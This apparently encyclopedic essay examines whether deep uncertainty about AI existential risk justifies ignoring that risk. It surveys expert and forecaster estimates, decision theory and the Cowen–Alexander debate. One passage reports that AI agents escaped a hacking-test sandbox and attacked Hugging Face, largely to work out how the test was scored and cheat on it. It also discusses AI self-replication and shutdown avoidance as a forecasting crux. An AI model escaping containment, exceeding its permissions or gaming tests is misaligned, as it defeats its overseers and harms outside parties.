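# Deep uncertainty about AI risk and whether it justifies ignoring the risk

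## What does it mean to be nearly clueless about AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over the future, or another disaster large enough to kill millions of people or wreck the institutions they depend on. AI has not yet caused extinction or a permanent loss of control, so nobody can estimate the probability of either from the frequency of past cases. Researchers who have estimated the risk anyway give figures from about 0.1% to more than 50%. Some people conclude from this spread that a danger nobody can measure deserves little weight. They may be right, but "nobody can measure it" can mean several different things, which economists, policy analysts and philosophers have spent a century distinguishing.

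### What the estimates are about

Part of the spread in estimates comes from people estimating different events, not from ignorance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" only for a world with no living humans, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if some people survived. That standard is hard to meet because humans live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Loss of control is a different event, and it need not kill everyone. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems to human intentions, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

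The figure of 10% recurs in this debate, but its meaning varies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Ten percent was also the median answer in a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But in the wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from an earlier round, the question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and set no deadline. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an MIT panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.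 The panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a bad enough run of cyberattacks could qualify through financial losses alone.

People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a probability estimate. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% for extinction with no time horizon, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how much the two disagree, because Williams's estimate has a time limit and a condition that Irving's, as listed, does not.

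Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, though. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) asked a sceptical group and a concerned group how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that holds world output below $1 trillion a year or population below one million for at least a million years. The sceptical group's median answer was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, about 170 times as high, although both groups were given the same definition. When the question covered a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%. The longer period accounts for some of that convergence, but the choice of event matters too. For example, the narrower definition would exclude a future in which machines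 permanently ruled over several billion people living in comfort.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.02 that their cellar will flood this year thinks a flood is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of fifty balls. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a flood would cost 50,000 and a dry year costs nothing, the expected loss is 1,000, so a barrier that reliably keeps the water out is worth buying for less than that.

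On the standard account, a person should choose the option with the highest expected value. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains that the probabilities in this calculation are the person's own credences at the time of decision, or perhaps the credences that their evidence supports. The calculation therefore does not require knowing the true frequency of anything, but it does require probabilities, and it is hard to say where the probabilities for AI risk should come from.

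### From Knight to deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from statistics of past experience. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The danger from advanced AI is clearly uncertainty in this sense, because humanity has no sample of other civilisations that built such systems.

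Knight thought Knightian uncertainty could enter into calculation. Where only a single instance is at issue, he wrote, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty", because the person turns an opinion into odds and treats it like any other odds. He added that sensible people hardly ever regard a case as truly isolated, since they face many similar decisions over a lifetime. He made an exception for decisions with one's whole fortune or life at stake, and a decision about human extinction looks like the collective version of that. Knight was describing how people think at least as much as advising them, so his remark does not prove that they ought to treat the two alike. But anyone who wants to leave AI risk out of their calculations because it is unmeasurable needs an argument beyond Knight's distinction.

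*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which models correctly describe how things work, what probabilities to put into those models, or how to value the possible outcomes.

AI risk has all of these gaps. On models, the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The two groups' probability estimates differed by a factor of 170. People also disagree about values, and Rosenberg and colleagues noted that not every participant would think it bad if AI displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. Under the "cannot agree"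 half of the definition, a society can be deeply uncertain even when each of its members feels quite sure. For an individual making a decision, disagreement among informed people is evidence to take into account, but it does not automatically leave that person with no view.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers use "clueless" more narrowly, to describe someone who has to choose between two actions and cannot tell which would have the better consequences. Greaves distinguishes two versions of this problem.

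Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay shifts other people's journeys by a few seconds and so changes which children those people conceive. A few generations later, the result may be a murderous dictator. But walking past could lead to a dictator in just the same way, and no evidence favours either story. Greaves argues that one should then have equal credence in both, so the imagined dictators add exactly zero to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. This is simple cluelessness, which she considers harmless.

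James Lenman objected that the argument relies on a principle of indifference (equal credence wherever there is no evidence either way), and that this principle leads to contradictions. Suppose all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The chance that it is red is one half if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but much smaller if we divide them into all the colours. Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle fails, and keeps a restricted version for stories that match each other exactly. This seems right, but it also shows that the principle is of little use for AI. Someone who argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one half because it either happens or doesn't is making the same mistake as someone who gives the book a one-half chance of being red.

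Complex cluelessness arises when there are substantial reasons to expect each of two actions to have the better unforeseen consequences, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons. Greaves's example is distributing bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators have good data on the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. Saving those children also makes the population larger, directly for decades and then through their descendants. There are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, and the effect may be bigger than the benefit to the children themselves. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation are not symmetric, so they do not cancel out.

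Greaves points out that a government considering war or a couple considering having children faces a problem with the same structure. Most people in these situations make a judgment and live with it. She leaves open whether this shows that the problem is shallow or only that people are used to it.

### Between ordinary uncertainty and total ignorance

A person is nearly clueless about a question when they have some evidence about it, but too little to narrow the reasonable credences to a range that settles the decision they face.

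Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gave an example of near-cluelessness in September 2026. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, and then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. Someone can consistently say both if they have reasons to reject both one in a billion and near-certainty, but no method for choosing between 3% and 15%.

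Philosophers disagree about how to represent this state of mind. Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position has a set of probabilities rather than a single credence. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, prefers to keep a single credence and call it fragile, meaning that further evidence or reflection could easily change it. Ten more tosses would hardly change a 50% credence that a well-tested coin will land heads, but one good conversation might double a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe. Lewis also observes that people would still sense a deeper problem even if everyone agreed that credences must be precise. Fragility suits near-cluelessness because both come in degrees.

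### Size and sign

Hinton is uncertain about the size of the risk, because he does not know how probable the catastrophe is. Uncertainty about how bad it would be is also uncertainty about size. In the same interview he said "We should obviously be cautious", so he had little doubt about which direction to act in.

Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether an action would make things better or worse overall. For example, a company that regards advanced AI as dangerous may not know whether it would help to stop building it. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish newspaper's summary of the debate, reports Irving as saying that the leading laboratories could simply stop on their own if they wanted to. It also reports Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that senior people inside the laboratories see themselves as the good side and believe that stopping would make matters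 worse. Outsiders have reason to discount that belief because it is very convenient for those who hold it, but it isn't absurd, since a careful company that withdraws may leave development to careless ones. *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum post on a philosopher's paper, extends this worry to efforts to reduce the risk of near-term extinction in general, because the indirect effects of people's actions are both hugely important and inscrutable.

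People easily confuse these two kinds of doubt. Someone who says "We have no idea how big the risk is" is expressing doubt about size, and can still be confident that a particular safety test would help. Greaves's cluelessness is fundamentally about sign, meaning whether one action would have better or worse consequences than another.

### A worked example

Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit, that a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, and that the precaution removes a tenth of the catastrophe's probability, p. These costs are inventions for the sake of illustration. Without the precaution the expected loss is 1,000p. With it the probability falls to 0.9p, and the expected loss is 900p plus the 1 unit spent. The net gain from taking the precaution is the difference:

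net gain = 1,000p − (900p + 1) = 100p − 1

The gain is positive whenever p is above 1%. This 1% is the action threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which a given precaution is worth taking.

Now suppose p could be anywhere between 0.12% and 20%, the two medians from Rosenberg and colleagues. At the bottom of the range, the net gain is 0.12 − 1, or −0.88 units. At the top, it is 20 − 1, or +19 units. The range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so someone who knows only that p lies in this range cannot yet tell whether the precaution is worth having, and is nearly clueless about this decision.

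People who are nearly clueless about this decision might not be nearly clueless about another, even with the same evidence about the probability of catastrophe. The probability above which a precaution is worth taking equals its cost divided by the product of the loss it guards against and the fraction of the risk it removes. If the catastrophe cost 100,000 units instead of 1,000, this threshold would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and the precaution would be worth taking at every probability in the range. If the catastrophe still cost 1,000 units but the precaution cost 25, the threshold would rise to 25%, and the precaution would not be worth taking at any probability in the range.

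The example also assumes that the precaution lowers p. If it raised p by a tenth instead, the net gain would be −100p − 1, which is a loss at every value of p and a larger one the more dangerous AI is. Better information about p would not help someone who did not know which of the two formulas applied.

### What "ignoring the risk" could mean

Someone who says that AI risk may be ignored could be claiming that p is low, which in the example means below 1%. This claim about the world needs support like any other. Even if p is low, that does not by itself justify inaction. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a sceptic who said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

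The claim could also be about weight. A person might accept 5% as their best estimate of p but hold that it should count for less than a 5% based on accident statistics, because so little evidence supports it. If they divided it by ten, they would treat the risk as 0.5%, and the precaution would produce a net loss of half a unit.

A third possibility is that nobody acts wrongly by declining the precaution, because some reasonable values of p favour it and others do not. This is the weakest of the three claims, because the same reasoning also permits taking the precaution. A government could use it to defend inaction, but critics could not use it to object to a government that acts.

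Near-cluelessness about p might justify a credence below the action threshold, a discount on a credence above it, or only a permission to do nothing. An argument can establish one of these without supporting the others. Which of them is justified, if any, may also depend on whether the sign is in doubt too.

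## How far apart are the estimates, and can they be trusted?

The range from 0.12% to 20% in the worked example comes from estimates that 22 people made in 2023. Larger groups have answered similar questions since then, and their typical answers lie closer together. That doesn't show that the answers are right, because nobody has yet found a way to check them.

### The newest estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers under two assumptions about AI progress. Under slow progress, AI in 2030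 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The medians without either assumption come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of an article by the news agency.

| Who answered, and on what assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
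| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 is about twice the superforecasters'. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity, the gap was almost sixfold. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the 2022 figures as 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure has hardly changed since then, while the experts' has more than halved. But the institute drew its experts from different pools, and the 2022 pool included researchers who specialise in existential risk, so some of the apparent convergence may just reflect a change in who answered.

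The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters thought this more likely than experts did, with a median estimate of 70% against 62%. The superforecasters' doubts seem to be about whether such events would grow to kill hundreds of millions.

AI Impacts asked a different question in its survey of AI researchers. It emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Their mean probability of extinction or lasting disempowerment was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least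 25%. In an earlier round, answers ranged from 0% to 100% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

The expert panel's 5% and the researchers' 10% are compatible because they answer different questions. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and includes outcomes in which nobody dies, while the panel's question covers only outcomes with more than 800 million deaths. Neither sample represents everyone who works on AI. AI Impacts suspects that it reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues where it found participants.

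The same survey gives a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure in it. AI Impacts asked in which year there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the answer was 2042. It also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the answer was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart. If wording can shift respondents' estimates of timing by half a century, their 10% estimate for extinction probably isn't firm either.

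Even specialists can misreport survey results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains that the institute first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected.

Two other sources of recent figures have stronger selection bias. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study behind the MIT panel's estimates for 24 kinds of risk by 2030, asked experts how severe each harm would be over five years, but only for the kinds of risk they said they knew about. People who choose to study a particular harm may well think it is larger than others do. The higher figures from inside the companies come from individuals who chose to speak. SMARTmania's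 *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of filmed interviews, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a number he finds absurdly high. The interviewers, from the non-profit Palisade Research, found people through their own contacts and concede that safety staff are over-represented.

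Some current estimates are missing. The 2026 panel's headline results concern the death of 10% of humanity, and the most recent superforecaster estimates of extinction itself seem to date from 2022 and 2023. The AI Impacts figures were published in September 2026, but the researchers gave their answers in December 2024. In that survey, 34% preferred a slower pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, and neither result is a probability of catastrophe, but opinion may have shifted since 2024.

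### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. Partly to test this, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It paid 22 people to take part over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

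The participants read each other's arguments, debated on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, each side could state the other's case much as the other side would have, but they still disagreed. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2%, below the lowest among the concerned, which was 2.4%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments had begun to take the risk seriously rather than because a sceptic had persuaded them.

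The main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For 33 of them, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the long-run risk if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Sceptics said such a demonstration would sway them in a way that theoretical arguments had not. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years went by without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

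That sounds like stubbornness, but part of it is arithmetic. A person's credence today has to equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant at 25% who sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate must rise to 29.7%:

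0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The same rule applies to a sceptic who starts at 0.1%. They cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So no question could close much of the gap on average unless the sceptics already thought the alarming answer fairly likely, and then their starting estimate would be higher than 0.1%.

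The questions people usually argue about, such as AI's near-term economic effects, explained little of the disagreement. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They disagreed about whether such systems would tend to develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450.

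Most of the cruxes will not have an answer until 2030, but something close to the best of them has already happened. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test was scored and cheat on it. Sceptics had asked for this kind of real-world demonstration, but the crux involves an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown, which is different from breaking out of a test to get a better score. It would be useful to know what the eleven sceptics make of the attack. The institute's panel gave its latest answers a month before it happened.

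### The case against using the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known attack on such estimates. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, though not to people making them as an academic exercise. They argue that a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not a justification unless the forecaster can defend it to someone who doubts it.

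One way to defend a probability is to count similar cases, which together are called a reference class. A car insurer can look up past accidents among comparable drivers, and its estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it compares. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the uncertain questions. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgment, but argue that it takes far more for AI extinction than for wars or currency crises.

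Another way to estimate a probability is to derive it from a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics links an asteroid's size to how often such asteroids hit and how much damage they do. There is no such theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive from the amount of computation in a human brain, but these estimates depend on assumptions much less certain than the physics of impacts, and they don't address whether people could control such an AI.

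That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could justify that trust, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below a floor ε, which they set at 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong on only a fraction ε of the questions. On each of those, the forecaster loses only about ε under the logarithmic score, a standard rule that rewards giving high probabilities to what actually happens, so the average difference is about ε². Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1, and the noise in an average over N questions is √(0.1/N). Getting this below ε² takes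 on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, which is a hundred million.

The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, because most of the luck would cancel out. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. Their conclusion still holds for AI, though, because no forecaster has a record on a thousand rare catastrophes, and a good record on floods and bank failures might not carry over to AI anyway.

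They also think the published estimates are probably too high, because people who become AI researchers tend to believe that AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case. That is a respectable principle in politics, but it doesn't help determine whether the true figure is above or below 5%.

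### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2023 collaboration and later at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, and that stating them as numbers makes them easier to understand. Narayanan and Kapoor call some policies helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may take "negligible" to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion. Their claim that restricting AI would increase the risk is also a forecast, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be.

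Hickman gives the example of two people, a sceptic who puts the risk at about one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic might move to one in a thousand and the worried person only to 10.2%, because the sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the worried person 80%. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in a hundred thousand, ten times the original estimate. This helps her case, since nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

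Hickman also defends forecasts of events with no good reference class, using the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question was settled within weeks, and it concerned a kind of event that forecasters have practised on for years. The example shows that changes in an estimate can be informative, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that estimates of the chance of AI extinction are roughly right.

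Another reply comes from a reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader argues, the two cannot be confident that strict policies are unnecessary either, and a policy that has to make sense if the risk is negligible should also have to make sense if it is high. This seems right. The arguments that the estimates are unreliable apply to 0.12% as much as to 20%, and whether an unpredictable danger is likely to be small is a separate question.

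A second reader raised a less discussed problem, which is that a risk estimate may be low only because it assumes people will act to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure we would deflect it, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cite that figure as a reason not to deflect it. Estimates of AI risk have the same problem. The three concerned participants who lowered their figures because they expected regulation were estimating the risk in a world that takes precautions. Survey answers may already count some of the benefit of a precaution. If so, they understate p in the worked example, which is the risk without the precaution.

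### How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Forecasters have a track record on AI capabilities, and most of them expected slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. By Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

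People with the most dramatic expectations have erred in the other direction. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%. They were assessing their own predictions, but they published a result that was unfavorable to them.

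This record weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who insists on using the estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They reason that training in forecasting usually improves accuracy more than knowledge of the subject does, but it has not done so lately for forecasts of AI capabilities.

The superforecasters could still be right about catastrophe even if they were wrong about the speed of progress. The panel's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5% with no assumption about speed, and at 10% if progress is rapid. This suggests that if they have underestimated progress but are otherwise right, correcting the mistake would roughly double their estimate. That increase matters, but it is much smaller than the 170-fold gap in 2023 between people who agreed that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant work this century.

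Forecasting skill may also decline over longer periods. Most of the evidence that some people are reliably good at forecasting comes from political questions resolved within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question in the best-known programme stayed open for 214 days. On some questions, experts forecasting 25 years ahead still do better than simple extrapolation, but they are much less accurate than over the short term. Skill can fail to transfer even between closely related tasks. AI systems now match the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But earlier systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", and a forecast of catastrophe depends on a series of such conditions.

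### What the spread shows

The institute picked its 22 participants for their disagreement, so the 170-fold gap overstates how far apart forecasters generally are. The twofold gap between the 2026 medians is an underestimate, because medians don't show how far individual forecasts are from the middle. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the founding paper of the institute's panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If that holds for catastrophe too, each expert would still be quite unsure even if they settled all their disagreements.

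The spread is also not a margin of error, which comes from a known method of measurement and narrows with more data. Eight weeks of work barely narrowed the 2023 gap, and one of the questions that participants found most informative was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. There are good reasons to pay attention to one's peers, but doing so means that the estimates are not independent, so a cluster around one number is weaker evidence than it looks. In an extreme case, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and arrived at 10%, the same as the researchers' median. As he says, the models were probably reproducing their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

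The evidence puts only loose limits on p. It consists mostly of arguments, analogies and a few years of observations of systems weaker than the ones in question, and well-informed people who have heard the same arguments can weigh them very differently without making an obvious mistake. With the 1% threshold from the worked example, the precaution would be worth taking on either of the panel's overall medians for 2100, but not on the median of the 2023 sceptics. Nobody has a test that would show which group to believe until much later in the century.

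## Does "nobody can predict this" imply that the risk is small?

The economist Tyler Cowen came close to arguing that if nobody can test whether 0.12% or 20% is closer to the truth, it is reasonable to treat the danger as small until someone finds a better method. His 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, started a debate about what follows from the future being hard to predict.

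### Cowen's argument

Cowen thinks most living Americans are poorly prepared for AI because they have known neither radical technological change nor much physical danger. He expects AI to overturn a great deal and to do more good than harm. He compares it to the printing press, and says nobody who saw the first presses had any real idea of what would follow. The press made the scientific revolution possible, but it also spread the writings of Hitler and Mao. Cowen mentions the Wars of Religion too. He says the same of fossil fuels and fire, but thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have all three.

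He concludes that nobody can predict the long-run or even medium-run effects of AI. He thinks the right response to forecasts of extinction is "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction as a distant possibility, like every other specific future. He also thinks that people who argue about AI at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than how a whole society would hold together through the change.

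Cowen then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the stable period is ending with or without AI. He adds that going ahead at least brings benefits, including help with other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. "So we should take the plunge", he writes. He still supports technical work on AI safety and has funded some of it.

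The historical examples give less support than they seem to for the idea that unpredictable risks are small. If nobody foresaw the effects of printing, nobody foresaw the bad ones either, so a failure to foresee harm isn't evidence that harm won't happen. Printing and fire did turn out well on balance, which is evidence that new technologies tend to, but it would be equally good evidence if people had predicted their effects perfectly.

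Cowen's claim about pessimism can at least be tested. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group became slightly less pessimistic over eight weeks of argument. This is weak evidence against his claim, because most of that group had probably done their arguing long before the study began.

Agnosticism also counts against Cowen's own optimism. Cowen and Balwit (2025) wrote in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* that AI could bring unprecedented flourishing and would cause a crisis about what it is to be a person. The Cato Institute lists Cowen among the signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, a note on an interview with him, quotes him as saying he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. These opinions about how the future will go may be good ones, but someone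 who holds them is relying on more than ignorance.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. Alexander objected to this inference, although he also thought that humanity would probably survive, putting the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

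Alexander's main example is an alien starship a hundred miles long that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what to expect, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship was nothing to worry about. He admits that he can't tell what the strong version of Cowen's argument is, so he offers three guesses and argues against each.

### A low base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Perhaps Cowen means that the base rate for events that kill all of humanity is very low, and that only strong evidence should move anyone's estimate away from it. On this reading, the estimate stays low because there is no strong evidence when so much is uncertain.

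Alexander replies that the answer depends on which past cases we compare AI to. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has caused human extinction, which suggests an extinction rate near 0%. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species arose from an earlier one, and says the new species wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a rate near 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis".

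Putting the two records into a formula shows how much the choice matters. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that something will happen next time from s occurrences in n past cases:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the ancestral species. Even the comparison with inventions leaves p roughly at the 1% action threshold in the worked example.

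Neither record is very good evidence. In some of Alexander's dozen cases, one population may have gradually turned into the next instead of being wiped out. Anyone counting inventions lives in a world that none of them has destroyed, so they would find no such disasters even if the danger had been considerable.

Alexander later accepted part of this reading. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he writes that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted for eons, which should give anyone a low starting estimate for AI. He adds that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so one can't just treat it as a typical technology. His estimate in that post is 20%. A low starting estimate is therefore defensible, but it depends on knowledge about technologies, and the argument was supposed to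 start from our lack of knowledge.

### One bad outcome among a hundred

Cowen's remark that all the possibilities are distant suggests another reading. If extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, its probability might seem to be 1%. Alexander applies this reasoning to the starship. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago and left the ship empty. By imagining enough such possibilities, he could get the chance that they kill everyone below 0.5%.

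This way of counting relies on the principle of indifference, so the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, as with the book whose cover may be "red" or "not red". The same thing happens with AI:

| How the futures are listed | Entries | Catastrophic entries | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes most people richer; AI changes little; AI causes a catastrophe | 3 | 1 | 33% |
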